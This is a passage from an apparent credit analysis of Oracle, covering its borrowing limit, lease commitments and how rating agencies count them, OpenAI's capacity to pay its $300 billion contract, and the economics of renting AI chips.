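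Critics also point to two exclusions from the limit. The first is the refinancing of existing debt. Replacing an old bond with a new one leaves Oracle's total debt unchanged, although Oracle will pay more interest on the new bond. More seriously, the limit covers only money from the capital markets, so it excludes credit from suppliers and new data-centre leases. Oracle could keep the promise in full and still owe considerably more in 2030 than it does now.

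### Whether $20 billion is enough

Oracle has used the whole allowance, so to keep its promise it must raise no new money from investors until June 2030. Whether it can do so depends on the deficits between now and the middle of fiscal 2028.

On S&P's July forecasts, Oracle would be about $16 billion short of cash by May 2028, even if it refinanced every bond that fell due. S&P expected it to spend about $67 billion more than it generated over fiscal 2027 and 2028. Oracle used $5.4 billion of that in the first quarter, which leaves about $62 billion, and ordinary dividends at the current rate of $2 a share would take another $11 billion. Oracle had $36.4 billion of cash and $19.9 billion from the November sales, after costs, to cover this. To finish with the $10.8 billion it held in May 2025, it would have to do $27 billion better than S&P expected.

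That is possible. S&P made its forecast before Oracle's strong first quarter, and Oracle's own target of positive free cash flow by the second half of fiscal 2028 implies smaller deficits than S&P forecast. Excluding prepayments, operations brought in $13 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. If they brought in that much every quarter and the net outlay was $70 billion, the year's deficit would be $18 billion, compared with S&P's forecast of $42 billion.

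But one quarter is a poor guide to Oracle's cash flow. Its operations brought in about $8 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and only $2.1 billion in the second. If the deficits turn out closer to S&P's forecast, Oracle could ask for more prepayments, buy more equipment on credit, cut its dividend, slow down its building or break the limit.

S&P assumed in July that Oracle would raise more capital after this year. After the November sale, Fitch did not expect Oracle to raise any material amount over the period Fitch's rating covers. Fitch had seen the first-quarter results and the new targets, which S&P did not have in July.

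### The shares since the investor day

The rise of 28 October lasted one day. The shares fell 3.5% on 29 October and 6.4% on 30 October, before Oracle had announced any sale, and another 8.8% on 2 November to close at $119.22. They recovered some of the loss the next day. About half of the 17.5% drop came before the announcement, so attributing the whole drop to the fundraising, as some coverage does, overstates its effect.

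The shares then fell much further. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak* on 21 November that Oracle had publicly declared itself fully funded after another week of heavy losses. On 4 December, the day of the reports about OpenAI's revenue, the shares closed below $100 for the first time since May 2023. The title of Phillips (2026), *One of the Worst Decisions in Business History*, comes from the investor Steve Eisman, who said that Oracle's reliance on OpenAI could turn out to be one.

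Investors who bought at $116 in November had lost about 14% in a month. Another sale would now be unpopular and expensive, which makes Oracle's promise to sell no more shares easier to believe, but also weakens the protection lenders get from its willingness to sell shares if its rating is in danger. The terms of the November sale also generally bar Oracle from selling more stock for 60 days.

Oracle will report its second-quarter results on 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Shares Remain Below Four Moving Averages Ahead of Dec. 14 Results* (2026). It has forecast revenue growth of 30% to 34% for the quarter. Lenders will learn more from the cash deficit, which was $10 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, and from the share of the quarter's equipment that customers paid for in advance.

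## How much Oracle owes once leases are counted

At the end of May 2026, Oracle had borrowed $129.5 billion, or 4.3 times its EBITDA. It had also committed to pay more than twice that amount in rent and electricity for data centres, most of which it could not use yet. There is no agreed way to count these commitments, so estimates of what Oracle owes range from under $100 billion to more than $400 billion.

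| What counts as debt, 31 May 2026 | Billions of dollars | Multiple of fiscal 2026 EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowings minus cash | 98.2 | 3.3 |
| Borrowings | 129.5 | 4.3 |
| Borrowings and leases that have begun | 167.4 | 5.1 |
| The same, plus an estimated present value for leases that have not begun | 316.7 | 9.7 |
| The same, but with all the future rent at face value, plus purchase obligations | 440.7 | 13.5 |

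The last three rows use EBITDA before operating-lease costs ($32.7 billion instead of $29.9 billion) to avoid counting rent as both a debt and an expense.

Oracle intends to spend its cash on data centres, so subtracting that cash from its debt makes less sense than it would for a company that could use the money to repay its lenders. S&P's forecast deficit for fiscal 2027 alone is larger than the $31.3 billion that Oracle held in May. Net debt also lags behind borrowing, because selling a bond raises Oracle's debt and cash by the same amount, and net debt doesn't change until Oracle spends the money. *Oracle Lease Commits*, from the credit-research firm CreditSights, described net leverage in late 2025 as stable at 2.8 even though debt was rising.

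Leases that have begun are already on Oracle's balance sheet, at $37.9 billion in May 2026, up from $16.4 billion a year earlier. Oracle will pay $53.3 billion over the rest of their terms, and the difference is the interest built into the rent.

Purchase obligations are the smallest item, at $13.3 billion, and mostly cover electricity. *Leases, Other Commitments and Certain Contingencies* (2026), a schedule in Oracle's accounts, shows $1.8 billion falling due in fiscal 2027, about $1 billion in each of the next four years and $7.5 billion later. Few lenders would call the next decade's power bills debt, since electricity is a running cost, but these contracts are unconditional, so Oracle has to pay even if it has no customer for the computers. After May it signed another $19 billion of unconditional commitments, for cloud infrastructure assets over five years.

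### Why a signed lease stays off the balance sheet

Under ASC 842, the American accounting standard for leases, a tenant records a liability when the lease begins, the day the landlord makes the building available. The liability is the present value of the rent, which is the sum that would cover all the payments if it earned interest until each one fell due. Oracle generally uses its own borrowing rate for this calculation, according to its *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026).

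Suppose Oracle agrees in 2026 to rent a data centre for $1 billion a year for 17 years, starting in 2028. The agreement adds nothing to Oracle's liabilities until the landlord hands over the building. Oracle then records a liability of about $9.8 billion, if its borrowing rate is 7%.

The rule is based on the idea that neither side has delivered anything before the handover. If the developer never finishes the building, the tenant normally owes no rent. The rule is stricter than the previous one, which let American companies keep many leases off their balance sheets for the whole term. Companies must still disclose large leases they have signed that have not yet begun, and Oracle does so in a note to its accounts.

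CreditSights reported that the lease total in that note rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in one quarter of 2025. At that point Oracle expected the last of the leases to begin in fiscal 2028, according to the filing quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals*. By May 2026 the total was $260 billion and the last start date had moved to fiscal 2029, either because Oracle had signed newer leases or because some projects were running late.

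Oracle had $288 billion in future lease commitments at 31 August 2026, the latest quarterly figure, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*. Leases drop out of this total when they begin, and Oracle was opening data centres that summer, so it probably signed more than $28 billion of new leases in three months.

Other technology companies have made lease commitments on a similar scale. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, puts the combined total for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion, of which Oracle's share is a little over a fifth. Bawa (2026), in *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*, notes that Microsoft and Meta both had larger lease commitments than Oracle when S&P cut its rating. The size of the commitments alone can't explain the downgrade. Microsoft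 and Meta earn much more than Oracle, so they could pay similar rents even if the new data centres earned less than expected.

### What each agency adds, and when

S&P's debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 3.6 for May can't include all the leases and power contracts that PPC Land lists among S&P's additions to debt. S&P normally subtracts a company's spare cash from its debt. Oracle's borrowings plus existing leases, minus cash, come to $136.1 billion, which is 3.5 times its EBITDA before rent, stock pay and restructuring costs. Each extra $10 billion of debt would raise the ratio by about 0.25, so S&P's figure leaves hardly any room for leases that had not begun.

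S&P's forecast leaves room for some of the signed leases that haven't begun. If Oracle's EBITDA reaches $45 billion in fiscal 2027, as in the earlier illustration, a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 4.4 means $198 billion of adjusted debt. S&P's forecasts for cash flow and share sales, after dividends, imply that borrowings minus cash will be about $126 billion by then. That leaves roughly $72 billion for leases, which is nearly twice the amount on the balance sheet in May 2026 but well under half the total if every signed lease had begun. S&P therefore seems to add each lease around the time it starts.

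Moody's also counts leases that have begun, but it usually doesn't subtract cash from debt, which is probably one reason its ratio for Oracle is higher than S&P's. It reflects the unopened data centres mainly in its negative outlook.

Fitch sets two limits on Oracle's debt relative to its earnings, one that leaves leases out of debt and one that includes them. In the ratio without leases, a new lease doesn't raise debt, but it lowers EBITDA because Oracle deducts the rent as an operating cost. In the ratio with leases, Fitch adds the lease to debt and adds the rent back to earnings. An unopened data centre presumably affects neither ratio, since Oracle isn't yet paying rent on it.

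Under all three methods, Oracle's leverage can therefore rise over the next three years even if it signs no new leases. The agencies include the commitments it has already signed in their forecasts, but the latest ratio doesn't show them.

### What $260 billion of future rent is worth today

The $260 billion is the total of lease payments that stretch into the 2040s, so adding it directly to Oracle's bonds would overstate the leases, especially since the $129.5 billion excludes interest on the bonds. A fair comparison requires the present value of the lease payments, which can only be estimated with some assumptions because Oracle doesn't publish the rent for each year.

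Assume that all the leases begin now and run for 17 years, the middle of Oracle's range of 15 to 19. The rent is the same every year, Oracle pays it at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 7%, close to the lowest rate on its November notes. The yearly rent is then $260 billion ÷ 17, or about $15.3 billion:

*present value = 15.3 × (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁷) ÷ 0.07 ≈ 15.3 × 9.76 ≈ $149 billion*

Adding this to the reported debt gives about $279 billion, which is 9.3 times fiscal 2026 EBITDA. The result doesn't depend much on the details:

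| Assumption changed | Present value, billions of dollars | Total with borrowings, as a multiple of EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 9.3 |
| Discount rate of 5.7%, the average on Oracle's existing leases | 164 | 9.8 |
| Discount rate of 8% | 140 | 9.0 |
| Rent rises 3% a year | 142 | 9.1 |
| Leases begin in 18 months on average | 135 | 8.8 |

(The payments on Oracle's existing finance leases rise by about 3% a year, so the fourth row may be more realistic than flat rent.)

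As lenders charge Oracle higher interest rates, it will discount its future rent at a higher rate and so report a smaller liability for the same payments.

With the August figures, the ratio of debt plus leases to EBITDA is still about 9. On the same assumptions, the $288 billion of rent has a present value of about $165 billion, and Oracle's borrowings had fallen to $125.3 billion. Oracle (2026) reported that operating income for the quarter rose 57% from a year earlier, which lifts annual EBITDA to at least $32 billion.

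Rod Dubitsky, who argued in December 2025 that Oracle might fall to junk, also arrives at 9.3 in *AI Patient Zero* (2026). He calls this Oracle's real leverage and says it belongs to a company rated B or CCC, far into junk. He starts from different numbers, $135 billion of debt and about $300 billion of leases and equipment contracts, so the match is partly a coincidence. His ratio isn't directly comparable with the 3 he says investment grade requires, though he compares them, because the agencies' limits for Oracle apply to ratios that leave out most of the unopened data centres.

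### Why 9 is too high and 4.3 is too low

A ratio of 9 includes the rent on the new data centres but none of their revenue, because fiscal 2026 EBITDA came from the buildings Oracle was already using.

A fairer test would use the earnings Oracle might have once the leases have begun. Fitch expects revenue of more than $180 billion in fiscal 2029. If EBITDA before rent were half of that, $90 billion, the $316.7 billion of borrowings and leases in the first table would be 3.5 times EBITDA. If revenue reached only $120 billion with the same margin, the ratio would be 5.3. Both ratios exclude any further borrowing or leases, and Oracle has already added a little of each since May.

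Leaving the leases out understates what Oracle owes, because it has already signed them. Rent of $15.3 billion a year is about half of its fiscal 2026 EBITDA. If Oracle had been paying that rent in fiscal 2026, and the new buildings had earned nothing, EBITDA would have covered interest and rent only one and a half times, compared with six and a half times for interest alone. A credit rating is supposed to account for extreme cases like this.

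Nobody disputes that Oracle has promised to pay about $15 billion a year. The accounting therefore matters less than differing forecasts of what the data centres will earn, which account for most of the gap between a comfortable ratio and an alarming one.

### Who builds the data centres and who lends the money

Oracle's landlords are mostly developers that borrow heavily to build. A developer signs a long lease with Oracle, uses the lease to get a loan for building the data centre, and repays the loan with Oracle's rent. Oracle isn't the borrower, so the loan doesn't appear among its borrowings, but the lenders are relying largely on Oracle's credit.

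According to Ranganathan, the owner of the Michigan campus, RD Michigan Property Owner, issued $14 billion of debt to fund it, on terms linked to Oracle's credit rating. To use invented terms as an example, if the debt carried 7% interest and the owner repaid it in equal yearly instalments over a 17-year lease, Oracle's rent would have to be at least about $1.43 billion a year to cover the payments, or about $24 billion over the whole lease.

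In this example, the building's owner has $14 billion of debt. Oracle discloses $24 billion of future rent for the same building in a note to its accounts, but records nothing on its balance sheet until the lease begins. It would then record a liability of about $14 billion, if its own borrowing rate were also 7%. Adding the developers' debts to Oracle's lease commitments therefore counts the same money twice.

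Oracle has sometimes guaranteed a landlord's debt, which means it can owe money before the building is ready. For one of the leases in the $260 billion, it guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of the landlord's borrowing, which was due in September 2026.

### Blue Owl and the Michigan campus

In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, had backed out of funding the $10 billion Michigan project, which was meant to serve OpenAI, because it was worried about Oracle's spending commitments and rising debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt.

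The newspaper's account is plausible, since S&P and Moody's had both put Oracle on negative outlook five months earlier for much the same reasons. Blue Owl also had a commercial reason not to criticise a large tenant publicly. But investors often turn down projects over price, timing and control, and there isn't enough public evidence to establish which version is right.

The project got its funding elsewhere. The $14 billion of debt is more than the total reported in December, so either the campus became more expensive or the two figures cover different things. Lenders were still willing to fund the project despite Oracle's credit, though they may have charged more than they would have a year earlier.

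The episode still shows a weakness in renting. Oracle doesn't have to raise the money for its buildings, but developers do, and they look at Oracle's finances first. If they couldn't borrow, Oracle would owe less rent but would have nowhere to put the computers its customers have ordered.

### Renting compared with owning

The main argument for renting is that it saves cash at the start, when Oracle has least to spare. If $149 billion is roughly what the buildings are worth, Oracle would have to more than double its borrowings to own them. The developer also takes some of the risk, because it pays for cost overruns and delays before the handover and, when the lease ends, owns a building that may be out of date.

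Moody's objection, that Oracle can't sell a rented data centre or pledge it to a lender, matters most in a crisis. Companies that own their buildings often raise cash by selling them and renting them back, but Oracle can't do this with data centres it already rents.

Renting probably costs more in the long run too. The developer's lenders base their interest rate largely on Oracle's credit, so they are unlikely to charge much less than Oracle would pay to borrow directly, and the developer adds its own profit. Oracle accepts the extra cost in return for building faster than it could afford to alone.

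Oracle may also lease chips. On the December 2025 earnings call, according to AllMind's transcript, management said some suppliers might lease their chips to Oracle instead of selling them. Together with customers bringing their own chips, this would let Oracle "borrow substantially less than most people are modeling". Leasing chips would reduce Oracle's borrowing but add rent, so lenders would have to look for the obligation in a different part of the accounts.

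### Whether Oracle can get out of the leases

Some of the leases that have begun include options to end them early, but Oracle doesn't disclose how many or on what terms. Even less is public about the data centres that haven't opened. Mark (2026), in *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Oracle can't terminate its lease on one of them, in New Mexico, and has to pay rent whether or not the site has power. Lawyers call such terms "hell or high water" because the tenant must pay whatever happens.

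These terms seem to conflict with Oracle's assurance that it pays no rent until a landlord hands over a finished data centre with power. Both can be true if the New Mexico lease allows handover before the building has power, or if its terms cover only power failures after handover. In the first case, Oracle could be paying rent on a building it can't yet earn anything from.

Other leases may well be similar, because a lender who depends on the rent has a strong reason to insist that the tenant can't leave. If so, Oracle would find it harder to manage the mismatch between its leases and its customer contracts, which last five years at most.

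Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site, has about $18 billion of loans behind it, according to Insider Monkey's *Oracle’s AI Expansion Faces a New Test as Data Center Costs Rise*. Dubitsky cites reports that the debt had traded at 90 cents on the dollar despite the strict terms. He calls that near distressed, although traders usually reserve "distressed" for loans below about 80 cents. If Oracle really must pay in all circumstances, much of the discount probably reflects doubts about Oracle itself.

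American bankruptcy law treats leases differently from bonds. It lets a bankrupt company abandon a lease on a building, and it limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or, if greater, the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to three years. On a new 17-year lease, that is about two and a half years' rent. Assuming flat rent, landlords could claim roughly $39 billion of the whole $260 billion, whereas bondholders could claim everything they had lent. A court might treat some of these leases as loans, and Oracle would still owe any sums it had guaranteed. But in general, the leases do more to raise the risk that Oracle defaults than to reduce what its bondholders would recover if it did.

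## Whether OpenAI and other customers will pay for the capacity

Oracle can pay its landlords only if its customers pay for the computers inside the buildings. S&P estimated in July that OpenAI owed about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted revenue (RPO), or $319 billion. OpenAI is losing money heavily, and its sales stopped growing in the autumn. By its own forecasts, it can cover its losses for about two and a half more years, but its contract with Oracle runs for five.

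### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal* (Scott, 2026) reports that the main contract is worth $300 billion over five years. It presumably covers the 4.5 gigawatts of capacity that Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop in July 2025. OpenAI would pay an average of $60 billion a year, about twice what Oracle's whole cloud infrastructure business was earning in the summer of 2026.

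Estimates of OpenAI's share of the RPO differ slightly. Dubitsky puts it at about 45% of the $664 billion that Oracle reported for the end of August, or $299 billion, which is almost exactly the value of the contract. S&P's higher figure may be rounded, or it may include other agreements with OpenAI.

Oracle earns this revenue only as it provides the computing, so OpenAI's payments should start small. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity, by early September, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. Oracle had yet to deliver most of the 4.5 gigawatts.

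Customers' bills will grow quickly from the middle of 2027. *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026) reports that Oracle expects only 13% of its $664 billion in contracted future business, about $86 billion, to become revenue within a year. Oracle expects to recognise about half of the total within three years, so revenue from these contracts has to average about $122 billion a year in the second and third years. Oracle's original forecast, from September 2025, showed a similar increase, with cloud infrastructure revenue rising from $32 billion in fiscal 2027 to $73 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*. Oracle has since raised both figures.

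Oracle includes the OpenAI contract in its RPO. American accounting rules don't let a company count future revenue there if the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so OpenAI would probably owe Oracle a substantial penalty if it canceled. That would help Oracle only if OpenAI had the money to pay.

### Whether OpenAI will have the money

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss, including stock-based pay, of about $13.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Its spending sped up in the second half of the year, and it now expects to use about 80% more cash in 2026 than it previously forecast (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge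 to $45 Billion This Year*).

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026, OpenAI's forecast | 2027, OpenAI's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13 | 35 | 105 |
| Cash used | | 45 | 40 |

The revenue forecast for 2027 became much less believable in early December. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal plan. The *Journal*'s sources blamed this at least partly on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model.

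For 2027 revenue to reach $105 billion, OpenAI's annualised revenue would have to grow by about 10% every month from now until the end of that year. It grew faster than that between the second and third quarters, when revenue rose 50%, or about 14% a month, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Two flat months are a short record, and they followed the successful launch of GPT-6 in September. But each further month without growth raises the monthly rate needed to reach $105 billion.

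Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paying users and that advertising brings in $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. But advertising is still only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, and Anthropic, its main rival, had 1.7 times as much revenue as OpenAI in the third quarter.

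OpenAI is in no immediate danger of running out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash or easy to sell, it covers the $40 billion OpenAI expects to use in 2027 three times over.

The later years look harder. Dina reports that a presentation OpenAI gave in July put its total cash deficit from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion, about $100 billion more than OpenAI has now. If the deficit is $40 billion in 2027 and the rest is spread evenly over the next three years, OpenAI's present money will run out around May 2029. Oracle has promised investors at least $30 billion of free cash flow for its fiscal 2029, which ends that month.

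That date assumes OpenAI meets its revenue forecasts. If revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 and OpenAI spent as planned, it would use up $95 billion of its cash that year instead of $40 billion, and its money would last about 16 months. In practice it would spend less, because fewer users would need less computing and because it would cut its plans. Those cuts are the danger for Oracle, which sells computing to OpenAI.

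### Raising another $100 billion

OpenAI's current funding round is going badly. It cut the target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Huxiu. It has since given investors more time. The round values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to go public at a lower valuation unless opinion of AI improves soon.

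Lenders have also been cautious about OpenAI. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The Decoder reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had to cut a loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders couldn't agree on what the shares were worth.

OpenAI's best chance of closing the gap is to list its shares, which it plans to do in the first half of 2027. Anthropic raised $81 billion that way in November, so public investors will invest very large sums in an AI developer. They may invest less in one whose growth has stalled, but a sale even half that size would cover another year of losses at the planned 2027 rate. Oracle's lenders therefore have good reason to watch the listing as closely as Oracle's own accounts.

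Oracle is only one of the companies OpenAI has to pay. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, and had raised the figure to $856 billion by July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These figures are plans, so they may include computing that OpenAI hasn't yet contracted to buy. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030, which would be more alarming than a plan if OpenAI has signed contracts for all of it.

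Oracle's contract is more than a third of either total, so OpenAI would struggle to make deep cuts without paying Oracle less. If OpenAI had to halve its $856 billion plan but still paid Oracle in full, it would have to cut its spending with everyone else by 77%.

S&P says it tracks OpenAI's commitments to data-centre operators and chip makers as a sign of the company's prospects and market share. The figure is useful but ambiguous, because commitments rise both when OpenAI is winning customers and when it is promising more than it can afford. S&P would need to compare them with OpenAI's revenue, and the autumn's news about revenue was bad.

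On 20 November, Oracle declared that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract, and that media reports to the contrary would be wrong. The financing it relied on included credit from suppliers, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. If Oracle is right, it can deliver the computers, but its statement doesn't address whether OpenAI can pay for them.

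Dubitsky describes OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating." That fits how the buildings are financed, because developers would find it much harder to borrow against a lease with an unrated company that loses billions every quarter. Oracle takes the risk that OpenAI won't pay.

### What a shortfall would do to Oracle

According to PPC Land, S&P thinks OpenAI can pay Oracle only if demand for AI stays strong and OpenAI's models remain among the market leaders. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centres. It might be unable to end the leases, and would then have to find new tenants, probably on worse terms.

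S&P also thinks demand for computing could fall if leading AI developers can't raise outside money, or if they stop selling their services below cost. Either would hurt OpenAI and its rivals at the same time, so Oracle might be looking for new tenants when potential tenants had the least money to spend.

Suppose OpenAI owes Oracle $60 billion in fiscal 2029, the annual average under the contract, but pays 25% less. Suppose also that Oracle meets all its other targets and would have had $30 billion of free cash flow if OpenAI had paid in full. Oracle would already have bought the chips and would still owe the rent, so nearly all of the missing $15 billion would come out of free cash flow, reducing it by about half to about $15 billion.

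If Oracle lets the unused capacity to someone else, it gets part of the money back:

*free cash flow = 30 − 60 × share unpaid × (1 − new price as a share of the old)*

| Share of its bill that OpenAI fails to pay | Free cash flow if the capacity stands empty, billions of dollars | Free cash flow if Oracle lets it at half the price, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| 25% | 15 | 22.5 |
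| 50% | 0 | 15 |
| All | −30 | 0 |

The table leaves out the tax Oracle would save and the electricity it could save by switching off idle computers. The electricity saving would be limited, because 4.5 gigawatts running all year at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost only about $2.4 billion. The table also assumes that Oracle finds new tenants immediately.

Even a 25% shortfall in OpenAI's payments would strain Oracle's rating. Oracle's borrowings and signed leases were 3.5 times the $90 billion of fiscal 2029 EBITDA before rent assumed in the earlier illustration. Losing 25% of OpenAI's payments, or $15 billion, would raise that ratio to 4.2, and losing a third would raise it to 4.5. S&P measures leverage differently, so these ratios aren't directly comparable with its limit.

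OpenAI could cause a shortfall of this size without defaulting. If it persuaded Oracle to spread the $300 billion over seven years instead of five, it would pay about $43 billion a year, or 29% less. Oracle might well agree, because it would keep its largest customer for two more years, whereas suing could help to bankrupt that customer. Lenders would still see much less cash each year than Oracle had promised them.

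The damage also depends on when the payments stop. If OpenAI stopped paying in early 2027, Oracle could stop ordering chips for buildings that weren't ready, and its cash deficit might shrink for a while. The worst time would be just after Oracle had equipped the buildings and before OpenAI had paid for much of the equipment, which on Oracle's current schedule is fiscal 2028 and 2029.

### How much Oracle earns on rented chips

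Oracle could absorb lower payments more easily if its profit margins were wide. Maxson, the chief financial officer, said in September that Oracle converts about 100% of its after-tax EBITDA into free cash flow soon after a project starts running. This is plausible because Oracle has already bought the chips by then and has little left to spend. But the figure leaves out the cost of the chips, so lenders can't use it to judge whether the project will ever earn that cost back.

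S&P calls these economics opaque, but published figures allow a rough estimate. If the $300 billion pays for 4.5 gigawatts over five years, Oracle receives about $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt. Rent per gigawatt is roughly $2 billion a year, assuming the $260 billion of leases signed by May covers the eight or so gigawatts that Oracle planned to add by May 2028. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.5 billion.

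The cost of equipment is the largest and least certain item. Oracle had capital expenditure of $28.45 billion in the summer quarter and delivered 0.85 gigawatts, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. This probably understates the cost, since some customers supplied their own chips. In fiscal 2026 Oracle spent $55.7 billion and delivered about 1.16 gigawatts, or $48 billion per gigawatt, which is probably too high because much of the money went on equipment that wasn't yet in use.

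| Billions of dollars per gigawatt per year | Lower equipment cost | Higher equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Equipment, spread over five years | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| Rent | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Electricity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left over | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Margin | 31% | 9% |

Oracle still has to pay staff and interest out of what is left. In the lower-cost case, if Oracle borrowed the full price of the equipment at 7.8%, the average rate on its November notes, and repaid it evenly over five years, interest would take about $1.3 billion a year. If the $300 billion also covers Abilene, revenue drops to $11.3 billion per gigawatt. The margin then falls to 19% in the lower-cost case, and Oracle loses money in the higher-cost case.

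These estimates are too rough to establish what Oracle earns, but they show why S&P is uneasy. A plausible rise in equipment prices can turn a good contract into a poor one, and component costs have already been rising. Even in the better case, the margin is slightly below the 33% or so that cloud infrastructure would need for Oracle to meet its fiscal 2030 profit target.

The estimates are most sensitive to how long the chips last, and they assume the equipment is worthless after five years. If Oracle could rent out the same chips for another three years at half the price, it would earn about $20 billion more per gigawatt before rent and electricity, and returns would look respectable even in the higher-cost case.

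### When the first contracts end

Future demand for those chips and the buildings they sit in matters so much because Oracle's leases last 15 to 19 years, while its AI customers' contracts last up to five. If the leases run 17 years and the rent is the same every year, about $184 billion of the $260 billion falls due after the first customers are free to leave.

A customer contract that starts in 2028 ends in 2033, but Oracle's rent continues until about 2045, so Oracle needs three or four successive contracts of that length to fill each building for the whole lease. S&P's Andrew Chang told Ranganathan that Oracle can pay its landlords only if demand for AI several years from now is at least as strong as it is today.

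That may be too pessimistic for a building whose first customer has paid in full. Those payments should have covered the equipment, so Oracle would need only about $2.5 billion a year per gigawatt for rent and electricity. On the estimates above, it could cut its price by 80% and still cover both. The lower price wouldn't cover new chips, so this works only while customers still want the old ones. The mismatch is much more dangerous if the first customer stops paying early, because Oracle would also have to recover equipment costs from the next customer.

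The evidence on old chips is encouraging so far. Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-chief executive, said in September that customers had renewed or taken over all the GPU capacity whose contracts ended that summer, at prices 20% higher. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old. Oracle's customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs.

But those older GPUs date from before Oracle's large expansion, so there can't have been many of them. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 new ones that summer alone. Renting out a small number of old chips during a shortage is much easier than renting out several gigawatts of them in 2033, when other companies' five-year contracts will also be ending.

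### Other customers and other sellers

Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% from a year earlier to $7.4 billion in the three months to August, its latest reported quarter, while revenue from the rest of the company grew 3% (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle's stock moves higher on surging cloud infrastructure revenue growth*). Oracle said customers wanted more AI computing than it could supply.

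Oracle has other large customers besides OpenAI. Without OpenAI's $300 billion, Oracle would still have about $364 billion of contracted revenue, more than five times its total fiscal 2026 revenue. Alpha Spread's *Oracle Corp* lists xAI, Meta, Nvidia and AMD among the AI companies that had signed major contracts by September 2025. Meta can pay from its advertising profits. Nvidia and AMD are also safer customers than OpenAI, but both make AI chips, so a slump in AI spending would hurt them at the same time.

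Customers are paying for equipment in advance, which is further evidence that they expect to need it. Most of the new AI contracts Oracle signed over the summer had the customer prepay or supply the chips, according to AlphaSense. But the $75 billion of hardware that Oracle counted as prepaid or customer-supplied in June was only about 12% of the RPO. Most of it probably came with contracts newer than the big one with OpenAI, which would leave Oracle with the least protection on its largest contract.

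New sellers of computing power such as SpaceX will compete with Oracle for tenants, and if Meta joins them, one of Oracle's best customers will become a competitor. OpenAI is expanding its work with Amazon's cloud business, Huxiu reports, so it has alternatives to Oracle when its contract ends. S&P expects a collapse of OpenAI would seriously damage the balance sheets of Amazon, Google and Microsoft too, but in a slump they could use spare computers for their own work while they waited for prices to recover.

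How easily Oracle could replace OpenAI depends heavily on why OpenAI failed. If it lost its customers to Anthropic, people would still use AI about as much, and Anthropic would need somewhere to run its models. Oracle could offer it finished data centres with power and chips already in place, which are hard to find during a shortage. If OpenAI lost its customers to Google, which has its own data centres and chips, Oracle would gain much less. And if businesses decided that AI wasn't worth the price, Oracle would be competing for tenants with every other company that had built too much capacity.

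So far OpenAI's trouble looks more like a loss of customers to rivals. Anthropic is growing, and Forlini reports that Google's latest model has been taking market share. That explanation is less worrying for Oracle's lenders, but prices for computing may also be starting to weaken. In early December The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips, three months after Oracle described renewals at a 20% premium.

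## The Ellison family's Oracle wealth and its media deals

If OpenAI paid less than it owes, Oracle would have to borrow more, sell shares, cut its dividend or build less. Lenders would prefer any of the last three, but shareholders would bear the cost. The largest shareholder by far is Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle in 1977 and is its executive chair and chief technology officer. His family has bought two of Hollywood's biggest companies since August 2025, partly with borrowed money, so his personal finances could influence what Oracle does.

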